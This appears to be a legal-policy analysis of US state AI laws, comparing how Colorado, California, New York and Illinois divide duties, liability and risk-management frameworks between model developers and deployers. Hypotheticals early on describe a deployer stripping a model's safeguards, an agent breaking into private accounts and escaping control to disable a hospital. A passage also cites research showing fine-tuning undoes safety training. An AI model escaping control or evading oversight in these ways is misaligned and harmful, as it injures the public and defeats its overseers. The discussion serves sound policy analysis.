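A retailer pays for access to a frontier model that a large developer markets for office work, including hiring. The retailer builds an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to look up applicants online and rank them. It then removes the safeguards that stopped the model from guessing applicants' ethnicity and the agent from logging in to other people's accounts. The agent ranks applicants from one group lower and breaks into several private accounts.

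| Law | What the retailer owes | What the model's developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 Act, had it taken effect | Reasonable care, a risk program, an impact assessment, notices, explanations and appeals | Reasonable care over intended and contracted uses; documentation |
| Colorado 2026 Act | Notices, explanations, correction of data and human review | Documentation and notice of important updates |
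| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois Act | Nothing | A transparency report at release, a framework and risk assessments; an incident report if the harm is of a listed kind |

The two Colorado acts also treat removing the safeguard differently. Under the 2024 Act, the removal was a substantial modification because it created a foreseeable new risk of discrimination, so the retailer became a developer as well. Under the 2026 Act, a modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system is for. The agent ranks applicants with or without the safeguard, so removing it probably does not qualify. The model's developer marketed the model for hiring and remains responsible for its documentation.

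The retailer would have no duties under the frontier laws even if it removed every safeguard, because it trained no frontier model. The break-ins may be crimes under older law, but they fall far short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so the model's developer does not have to report them.

Now suppose the agent gets out of the retailer's control and disables a hospital's computers, and two patients die. Losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident if it causes even one death, and the developer must report the incident once it finds out. The retailer holds the agent's logs, so it will probably know first, but no frontier law requires it to tell the developer or the state. Members of the public may report incidents voluntarily. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required deployers to notify the attorney general when they discovered discrimination.

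### Can only developers control catastrophic risk?

Those who favor regulating only developers can argue that a model learns dangerous abilities in training, and the company that trains it can test for them before anyone else has access. A state can monitor these few companies more easily than the millions of people and businesses that use their models. The users who pose the greatest catastrophic risk, such as someone planning to release a pathogen, would ignore deployer duties such as impact assessments. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and withdraw the model.

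The main objection is that customers and other companies change models after release. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, could undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI ran that model itself and could have blocked the training. Firm A can't do the same once it publishes its weights, because it can't see what B does, repair B's copy or take it back. Deployers also make choices that developers don't, such as whether to connect an agent to a water plant's controls and whether an engineer has to approve each command.

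Defenders of the frontier laws can answer part of this by pointing to the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers foreseeable harm that a developer's deployment would materially contribute to. It's foreseeable that someone will strip the safeguards from an open model, so a large developer that publishes weights should assess how the model would behave without them. The developer decides whether to publish, and after publication no one can control every copy.

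That reply works for abilities the model already had. It works less well if B trains the model on specialist pathogen data and gives it an ability that A neither built nor foresaw. The laws also do not forbid A from publishing a model that does badly in tests. They require a large developer to write and follow a framework, but the company largely decides the limits on release.

Frontier AI laws should therefore start with developers, but the argument for doing so doesn't justify leaving out everyone else. Giving every user a deployer's full duties would burden thousands of harmless businesses with little benefit. Two narrower duties would fit the risk better. A company that makes a large or plainly dangerous modification to a model could be required to assess the result, and a business that gives an agent control of critical equipment could be required to report serious failures. Colorado's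 requirement that developers warn known deployers would also transfer easily. SB 53 makes developers publish information at release but doesn't require them to alert customers if they later discover a dangerous fault.

### Who pays when harm occurs

Dividing duties between developers and deployers leaves open who is liable for harm. In discrimination suits under existing state law, the Colorado 2026 Act requires courts to allocate relative fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and that the tool materially influenced the decision.

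Suppose rejected applicants win $1 million, and the court finds the lender 70% at fault and the software company 30%, making their shares $700,000 and $300,000. If the software company is bankrupt, the 2026 Act does not itself make the lender pay that $300,000, though existing law might. If the software company had sold the tool only for targeting advertisements, and the lender used it to refuse loans, the software company would owe nothing under this section.

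The two companies cannot undo this by contract, because a clause that makes the lender cover the software company's liability for its own part in the discrimination is void. Either company may still buy insurance. Without this rule, a large software company could insist on such a clause in every sale and would have less reason to test for bias. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new liability rules may lead companies to keep the governance measures that legislators removed from the statute. That is plausible for the lender, which would want impact assessments and testing records as evidence when a court divides the fault.

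New York's clause on fault, section 1427(3) of the RAISE Act, is much less detailed. It provides that nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. It doesn't make the other person liable or excuse the developer. It also doesn't address contracts or give courts a method for dividing fault.

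The clause will also rarely matter in a case under the RAISE Act itself. If the attorney general seeks a penalty because a developer published no framework, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that a terrorist caused an attack, since the violation was the failure to publish. The clause is more useful in an ordinary suit for negligence or wrongful death, which the act leaves available. There the developer could blame the attacker, or the customer who removed the safeguards, though it probably could have done so without the clause. General New York law would decide how far that defense succeeded.

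The word "factor" could matter more, because a developer might try to blame the model's own unpredictable behavior. SB 53 has no similar clause. AB 316, a separate 2025 California law, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Colorado's method would work poorly for catastrophes. It works for discrimination because the developer and deployer are both identifiable, can usually pay, and made choices that a court can compare. After a biological attack, the person most at fault may be dead or unable to pay. If a court assigned 90% of the fault to an attacker who couldn't pay, and each party owed only its own share, the victims would recover only a tenth of their losses. New York's legislators left that problem to existing law. That choice is defensible in a transparency statute, but it leaves developers with little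 idea of what they would owe.

### Exemptions for small companies

The Colorado 2024 Act exempted some small deployers from having to maintain a risk program, complete an impact assessment and publish a statement about their systems. To qualify, a deployer had to have fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees and could not use its own data to train the system. It also had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. Exempt deployers still had to use reasonable care and notify consumers. The Act had no matching exemption for small developers.

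A lender with 30 employees that used a purchased tool as instructed would have qualified for the exemption. If it retrained the tool on its own loan files, it would have lost the exemption, because the developer's assessment would no longer describe the tool in use. The exemption depended on both the company's size and whether it could rely on the developer's assessment.

The Colorado 2026 Act drops the headcount test. It requires less of both developers and deployers, and a deployer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which should give a very small lender some flexibility.

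The $500 million revenue threshold in the frontier laws works differently, because when a frontier developer falls below it, no larger company upstream has already assessed the model. A laboratory with 30 employees, $90 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish the basic transparency report when it releases the model, but no one has to assess the catastrophic risk. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research on AI models, whatever their size or the computing power they use.

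Revenue is an especially poor measure of a company's resources when most of its money comes from investors. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions is meant to keep the large-developer category focused on "well-resourced" frontier developers. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and sells almost nothing fits that description but falls below the revenue threshold. Ziosi lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law. New York's 2025 text instead counted a developer as large once it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, but the amendment removed that test.

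## The duty of reasonable care

The Colorado 2024 Act gave developers and deployers different tasks but held both to the same standard, reasonable care. To meet it, a company must take the precautions that a careful company in its position would take against risks it knows about or should foresee. The standard comes from negligence law, which lets people recover damages for harm that someone else's carelessness caused. Legislators in California and New York tried to impose a similar duty on frontier developers, but neither attempt lasted, and Colorado has since repealed its own version.

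### Care compared with a checklist

In the loan example, the software company knows of a risk if its own tests show that one ethnic group gets lower scores than other applicants who repay equally well. Postal codes often correlate with ethnicity, so a careful company would run this test. If the company never runs it, the risk is still reasonably foreseeable and the duty still applies.

If a statute required the lender only to follow a listed procedure, such as writing an assessment every year, the lender could measure a large gap between groups, record it, change nothing and still comply. Under a duty of reasonable care, the same lender would probably be in breach, because a careful lender would at least have tried a version of the tool without postal codes. The duty of reasonable care also covers precautions that legislators never thought of, but it gives companies less certainty than a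 listed procedure does, because only a court can finally decide whether they were careful enough.

The lender does not breach the duty if it tests properly and a bias still appears that nobody could have foreseen. Under Colorado's wording, a company that ignored an obvious risk was in breach even if its tool turned out to be fair. The attorney general could therefore act before anyone was harmed, whereas an ordinary negligence suit requires an injured person.

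### Colorado's duty and its presumption

As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's bill required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but only those arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses". The introduced version had no such limit, so a company that sold a tool for scoring loan applicants might also have had to guard against an employer's using it to screen job applicants. The deployer's duty never had this limit, presumably because a deployer chooses its own uses.

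The legislators then tied the open standard to each company's other duties, such as documentation for the software company and impact assessments for the lender. In a suit by the attorney general, the court had to presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had complied with its section of the act and with any rules the attorney general had issued.

Read literally, the clause is circular. The section that a company had to comply with also contained the duty of reasonable care, so a company would have had to prove that it took reasonable care before a court would presume that it had. A court would almost certainly have read the condition as referring to the listed steps, which is how the summary of the introduced bill explained it.

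The presumption was rebuttable, so the lender could have completed every step on the list and still breached the duty. Suppose its assessment showed that its cut-off passed far fewer applicants from one group than from another, and it kept the cut-off without considering alternatives. The attorney general could have used that assessment to show that the lender had not taken reasonable care.

### California's SB 1047

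Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two months before Colorado's bill, so the idea of a safety duty for frontier developers did not come from Colorado. The standard changed as the bill advanced. In the April 2024 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

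- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million in damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a person;
- other threats of comparable severity.

A developer that could rule out the possibility had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Other developers had to adopt safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down, and could not start training while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The same test also applied before release.

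The certification required more than reasonable care. A developer might run every test that a careful company would run and still be unable to certify, because it could not exclude a dangerous capability.

In August 2024, after criticism from AI companies including Anthropic, Wiener replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with reasonable care. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and it barred the release of a model that posed such a risk. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts were to consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Colorado had already enacted its own duty of reasonable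 care, but the shared phrase alone does not show that Wiener borrowed it from Colorado.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but his veto message did not criticize reasonable care as a legal standard. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, though he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

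Wiener replied that voluntary commitments by AI companies are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. He called it absurd to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it. Before the final vote, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had called the bill light-touch relative to the size of the risk.

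Newsom's objection to regulating by model size does not explain why later legislation left out the duty. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties only on companies with high revenue. His point about the setting in which a model is used applies better to loan scoring than to catastrophic risk. A lender's use of a tool shows that the decision is important, but someone seeking help with a pathogen may use the same chat window as a student doing homework.

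### New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases

New York's 2025 text applied the idea of unreasonable risk to a single decision. It barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model when the release would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the definition of critical harm: death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The developer's use, storage or release of the model had to cause or materially enable the harm through one of two routes:

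- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

The developer also had to adopt safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025).

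The word "unreasonable" mattered because no developer can reduce the risk from a capable model to zero. Suppose tests show that a model helps people with some biology training complete most steps of making a pathogen, and the developer could add a filter in a month that would block nearly all such help. Releasing the model without the filter would probably create an unreasonable risk. If the developer had already added the best available filter and the remaining help were slight, it would have a good argument that the risk was reasonable.

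Hochul signed this text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an archive entry for the bill she signed, therefore lists a ban on dangerous deployments as enacted law, although the March 2026 amendment removed it. When she announced the signing, Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states. She did not give a separate reason for dropping the ban.

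Uniformity cannot fully explain the ban's removal, because Hochul accepted other departures from California's law, including the 72-hour reporting deadline and a new state office. More likely, developers most wanted to avoid the ban because a state could use it to challenge a release. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, had called the bill unworkable, while more than 150 parents had asked Hochul to sign it unchanged. Bores presented the compromise as a victory that raised the minimum standard for AI safety laws.

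### What the frontier laws kept

Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mention "due care", another name for reasonable care, only in statements of intent. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's print of the amendment, states that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A court can use such a statement to interpret an unclear clause, but the attorney general cannot sue a developer for violating it.

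Both laws also preserve duties that arise under other law. New York's section 1424 makes the act's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and leaves existing rights and remedies intact. The act creates no private right of action, but that does not block a suit for ordinary negligence.

If an attacker used a frontier model to make a pathogen that killed 60 people, and the victims' families sued the developer, they would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the deaths, and what they lost. A court might not find that the developer owed a duty to strangers when a criminal directly caused the harm, and the developer would argue that the attacker could have succeeded without the model. The frontier laws could give the families evidence. A published framework records what the developer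 considered necessary, and the developer's risk summaries may show what it knew before release. If the developer broke its own rules, a jury could treat that as a sign of carelessness.

The suit would still come after the deaths, whereas SB 1047 and the 2025 text of the RAISE Act would have required developers to take reasonable care before releasing a model, even if no one had been harmed.

### The lawsuit and repeal in Colorado

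Colorado's duty was in political trouble long before anyone challenged it in court. Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have enforced it, joined Polis in asking for a delay in May 2025 and that August called the bill "really problematic". On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company described its general-purpose model Grok as a high-risk system under the act, because customers use it in decisions such as hiring. It made six constitutional claims:

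- The duty would compel xAI to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on fairness.
- The required disclosures would force xAI to take sides in a public controversy over bias.
- The act regulated conduct outside Colorado, since it covered a decision about a Colorado resident made anywhere.
- Its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits.
- Its key terms were too vague to tell companies what to do.
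- It violated equal protection by exempting AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, and the court agreed the same day. The department raised only an equal protection claim. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department argued that the act imposed liability based on "statistics alone" and so pushed companies to adjust their systems by race or sex. It also challenged the act's exemption for diversity.

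The department overstated what the act did in its argument about statistics. A gap between groups did not by itself breach the duty of care, and a company that had followed the listed steps started with a presumption in its favor. But the department identified a real difficulty. A lender can try to reduce a gap by dropping postal codes for everyone, which treats all applicants alike. If the gap remains, the lender may be tempted to set different cut-offs for different groups, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

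No court has ruled on any of these claims. On April 27, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from starting enforcement or investigations until the court ruled on a motion that xAI had not yet filed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described the order as a pause of the whole law. Legislators introduced the replacement bill four days after the order. The suit may have hastened the repeal, but Polis and Weiser had objected to the law long before the suit. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care among the most controversial elements that the 2026 Act omits.

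The case remains open. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on November 16, 2026, shows only one development since the repeal, a lawyer's withdrawal in October. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, suggests that the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot. The claims about the duty of care and the diversity exemption now look weakest. xAI could more easily rewrite its claim about compelled disclosure, because the 2026 Act still requires developers to supply documentation.

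The April order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, including the 2026 Act. It gives xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to file its motion, and it bars enforcement over alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court's ruling. The rules are due by January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. They were still an interim draft on October 26, when Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that final rules would come only shortly before companies had to comply. If Colorado adopted them on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file. Unless the court changes its order, the attorney general will probably be unable to enforce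 the new act when it first takes effect.

Colorado's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether a duty of care would work for frontier models. The equal protection claims would not apply to a duty to prevent mass casualties, because that duty doesn't require a developer to sort people by race or sex. A frontier developer could still bring the claims about vagueness and interstate commerce.

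### Can courts decide what care is reasonable?

A duty of care is fair only if companies can work out roughly what it requires. In established fields they can look to common practices, but frontier developers have had only a few years to establish any. xAI raised a similar problem about bias, arguing that efforts to rebalance a model have no logical end point, so a developer cannot tell when it has done enough. It cited research listing dozens of ways to measure fairness.

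These measures can conflict. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another would repay a loan, and a perfect tool approves exactly those people. The tool treats everyone who would repay alike, but its approval rates differ by ten percentage points. A lender that equalized the rates would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not. A court would have to decide which kind of equality the law protects before it could judge whether the lender had used reasonable care.

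Courts have long judged care without a settled practice to rely on. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held the owner liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting useful devices. In a 1947 case Hand set out a test for such decisions. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

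*B* < *P* × *L*

When a precaution only reduces the probability of a loss, *P* stands for the reduction. If an extra round of pathogen testing costs $20 million and the possible loss is $10 billion, reasonable care requires the testing when it lowers the probability of the loss by more than 0.2 percentage points.

For frontier models, nobody can measure well how much a precaution reduces the risk of harm. One expert might estimate one percentage point and another a hundredth of a point, and the two estimates lead to opposite answers about whether reasonable care requires the precaution. Jurors who have just heard about thousands of deaths may also find the omission of any precaution unreasonable. But everyone agrees that mass death is a harm, while experts on algorithmic discrimination disagree about which measure of fairness to use.

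Courts could therefore handle the clear cases. A developer that never tests whether a powerful model can help someone build weapons, or that ignores its own alarming results, is careless by almost any estimate. Close cases would remain unpredictable for some years, although California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which should gradually let courts compare a developer's conduct with what others do. The final version of SB 1047 would have made that comparison part of the test. The unpredictability of close cases is a better reason to give developers guidance along with the duty, as Colorado did, than to have no duty at all.

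### Does the duty deter when the harm exceeds the company's assets?

A duty that courts enforce through damages works partly by making carelessness expensive. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders usually do not have to cover the rest. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It seldom arises in lending discrimination, because each loss is modest and lenders can usually pay, but an AI catastrophe could bankrupt the developer.

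Suppose a release carries a 0.2% chance of an attack that would cause $100 billion in harm, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard reduces the expected harm by $100 million, so Hand's test requires it. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than those assets, so its expected liability without the safeguard is 0.2% of $10 billion, or $20 million. With the safeguard, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if the attack happens, so it would be spending $50 million to avoid $20 million in expected liability.

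The duty starts to deter this developer once it has more than $25 billion to lose, because 0.2% of that sum equals the cost of the safeguard. If victims could prove negligence only half the time, the threshold would rise to $50 billion. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth far more than either amount, so damages could influence them. Damages would have much less influence on a start-up, or on any company facing a small chance of a loss in the trillions.

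Supporters of liability have proposed ways to deal with harms too large for a developer to pay for. A state could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers' precautions, although insurers might refuse to cover the largest losses. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. A company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

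A state can also enforce the duty before any harm occurs, as New York's 2025 text would have allowed. Its maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million, less than the cost of the safeguard in the example, so a developer might have treated the fine as a business expense. A court order stopping the release would have been a stronger deterrent, because it would have delayed income even for a developer with few assets. To get one, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable before anyone had been hurt, and the developer would have held most of the evidence.

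## Required risk-management programs

Under a duty of reasonable care, a company chooses its own precautions, and a court may later decide that they fell short. Legislators can also require the company to maintain a program for finding and reducing risks. Colorado enacted this requirement for deployers in 2024 and repealed it in 2026. The states with frontier AI laws rejected a duty of care but require a version of this program from large frontier developers. Each developer must publish and follow its program but can decide how strict to make it.

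### What Colorado required of deployers

The lender in the loan example would have had to "implement a risk management policy and program" for its scoring tool. Colorado's act, as signed, required the program to specify the "principles, processes, and personnel" that the deployer used to identify, document and mitigate known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The lender's principle might be that no group's pass rate should fall below 80% of another's without a documented reason. Its process might be a monthly comparison of pass rates, and its personnel a risk officer who could suspend the tool. At the cut-off of 700, one group's pass rate was about 63% of the other's, so the officer would have had to act.

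The deployer also had to run the program as "an iterative process" over the system's life, "requiring regular, systematic review and updates." Article 9 of the EU AI Act contains almost the same phrase, so this device probably came from Europe too. The EU puts the duty on the provider, but Colorado's drafters moved it to the deployer.

A program had to be reasonable given the deployer's size and complexity, the nature of its systems, the sensitivity and volume of its data, and a recognized standard such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. A lender with 60 employees and one purchased tool could therefore run a much simpler program than a hospital chain with dozens of tools.

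The program governed the deployer's work in general, while an impact assessment examined a particular system or a set of comparable ones. Besides the yearly assessments, the deployer had 90 days to complete one after a substantial modification. As far as it could reasonably know, each assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits;
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about it;
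- the kinds of data that went in and the outputs that came out;
- the kinds of data the deployer had used to customize the system;
- the measures of performance and known limitations;
- what the deployer told consumers about the system;
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment.

After a modification, the deployer also had to state how closely its use of the system had matched the uses the developer intended. An assessment the deployer had written for another law counted if it was reasonably similar. Apart from these assessments, the deployer had to review each system every year to make sure it was not causing discrimination. An assessment could consist largely of predictions, but a lender, for example, could hardly do this review without looking at its past decisions.

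The assessment could come up to 90 days after the change, so a lender that made 5,000 decisions a month could have made 15,000 with the modified tool before finishing it. That delay is tolerable for loans because the lender can reopen a wrong decision.

The public would have seen only a summary on the deployer's website of the systems the deployer used, how it managed the risks of discrimination, and what information it collected. The attorney general could demand the policy and the assessments and could issue rules on what they had to contain. Documents the attorney general obtained this way were exempt from the state's open records law.

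Colorado's law didn't require developers to have a risk-management program, but they had to publish a summary of how they managed the risks of discrimination in the systems they offered. That summary is the law's closest counterpart to a frontier AI framework. The frontier laws require far more, but in both documents the company that builds the technology tells the public how it manages risk.

### What a frontier AI framework must cover

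Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The ten required subjects fall into four groups:

- To find and reduce risks, the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards based on its assessments, reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and uses outside assessors.
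- For security, it protects unreleased model weights and prepares to identify and respond to critical safety incidents.
- For internal use, it manages the risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.
- To keep the framework working, it draws on recognized standards and best practices, decides when to update the document, and sets up internal governance to make sure that staff follow it.

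A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer looks for, or applies, stronger safeguards. A developer might set one where beginners using the model complete laboratory planning tasks much more often than beginners using a search engine. The developer would then filter requests about pathogens and monitor accounts. It might set a higher threshold where the model can guide a beginner through the whole process, and refuse to publish the weights of any model that reaches it. SB 53 allows several tiers like these but doesn't specify the thresholds or the safeguards for each.

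The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. A developer that uses no outside assessors could probably satisfy that requirement by saying so and explaining why. A framework with no safeguards would probably not comply, because the definition calls for protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, but the definition does not rule out weak safeguards.

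New York requires more than California, because the New York State Senate's text calls for a description "in detail". A single sentence on the security of model weights might satisfy California's law but not New York's. Illinois uses California's wording. A developer will probably want one framework for all three states, so New York's wording may determine how detailed that framework is. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models nationwide.

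### Changes to the framework and reports on new models

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review need not lead to changes. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

Developers have 30 days after changing a framework to publish the change, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after the developer has acted on it. For example, a developer could change its framework on March 1, release a model under the changed framework on March 10 and publish the new rules on March 31.

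The transparency report makes such a gap harder to hide, because the developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Besides the basic facts required of every frontier developer, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfill its framework. The Illinois General Assembly also required these summaries to be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify.

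The two documents are most useful together. If a developer promises in its framework to use both a filter and account monitoring for any model past a certain threshold, but its report on a new model mentions only the filter, a journalist or the attorney general can see the difference and ask about it. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

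Each developer also has some control over when it owes a new report, because one of the ten subjects is how the developer determines that a model has changed enough to require one. Colorado's legislators instead wrote that test into the act. A frontier developer that writes a narrow test can make many small changes without a new report, though a court could still find that together they amounted to a substantial modification.

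### A binding promise without a minimum

| Point of comparison | Colorado 2024 Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The deployer, but the program must be reasonable | The developer, on ten required subjects | The developer, on the same subjects |
| Is it public? | Only a summary | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Is breaking one's own program a violation? | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
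| Does anyone check? | The attorney general, on request | No routine outside check | An independent auditor each year from 2028 |

A lender under the Colorado act had to "implement" its risk-management program, so ignoring the program altogether would have broken the law. But if the lender promised monthly checks, skipped one, and could show that quarterly checks were reasonable, no clause in the act made the broken promise a violation by itself. SB 53 has such a clause for large developers, with a civil penalty for violations.

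Unlike Colorado's law, SB 53 doesn't require a developer's risk-management program to be reasonable. Suppose Developer A promises not to release a model above its pathogen threshold until a filter blocks 99% of dangerous test requests, while Developer B promises to use filters "where appropriate". Both then release equally capable models above that threshold, with filters that block 95%. Developer A has violated SB 53, and Developer B probably hasn't, although the public faces the same risk from both models. Under a rule like Colorado's, the attorney general could have argued that B's program was unreasonable.

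The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, or to promise it vaguely. Publication gives them some reason to promise more, and more precisely, because business customers, insurers and legislators can compare frameworks and ask a developer with a vague commitment for a number like its competitor's. This pressure is probably strongest on companies that market themselves as careful, and weakest on those whose customers mainly want a cheap or unrestricted model.

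### From voluntary policies to a legal duty

The frontier AI framework is older than Colorado's act. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, seven months before Senator Rodriguez introduced his bill. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, with levels modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, the day Governor Polis signed the Colorado act.

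Four days later, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and would explain how the company planned to stay below those thresholds. They also promised to set up internal governance and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

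Nearly all of the Seoul commitments reappear in SB 53's list of subjects. The statute doesn't mention Seoul, but its findings credit developers' voluntary frameworks, which the Seoul signatories had promised to write. The important omission is the companies' agreement that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 makes a developer describe its thresholds but doesn't require it to stop when a model crosses one, unless its own framework does.

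### When a developer drops its strictest promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a promise of this kind, to pause training or delay deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

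SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and that framework described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 required Anthropic to publish the revised text and a justification within 30 days only if the commitment was also part of the compliance framework. Anthropic did publish its new policy and its reasons, so the public learned much the same whether or not the rule applied.

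California could not have prevented Anthropic from removing its commitment to pause. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to get approval for a new framework, give notice before adopting it, or make it as protective as the old one. The law also doesn't define a good justification for a change, so a developer could say that its competitors have not made the same promise. Once a developer has removed a commitment to pause, the attorney general can't seek a penalty for a later failure to pause. The law would have applied only if the commitment had been in the statutory framework and Anthropic had broken it before removing it.

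SB 53's ban on misleading statements is somewhat broader, because it covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including one in a voluntary policy. A developer that secretly abandoned a promise to pause but kept advertising the promise would probably violate the ban. The ban doesn't stop a developer from abandoning such a promise openly.

Under Colorado's design, if the lender replaced monthly checks with yearly ones because other lenders checked yearly, it would still have had to show that the new program was reasonable. It could have cited its competitors' practice as evidence, but the attorney general could have answered that the whole industry checked too rarely.

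If the law banned developers from weakening their frameworks, they would make fewer promises in them and could not correct a threshold that turned out to be needlessly strict. A more modest amendment would require developers to publish a material change 30 days before acting on it. Employees, customers and officials could then object while the old framework still applied, but the developer would keep the final decision.

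### Independent audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the statute and its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test independently whether a model can help someone make a weapon. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) accurately describes this as an audit of the developer's compliance. DLA Piper's (2026) description of Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models is too broad.

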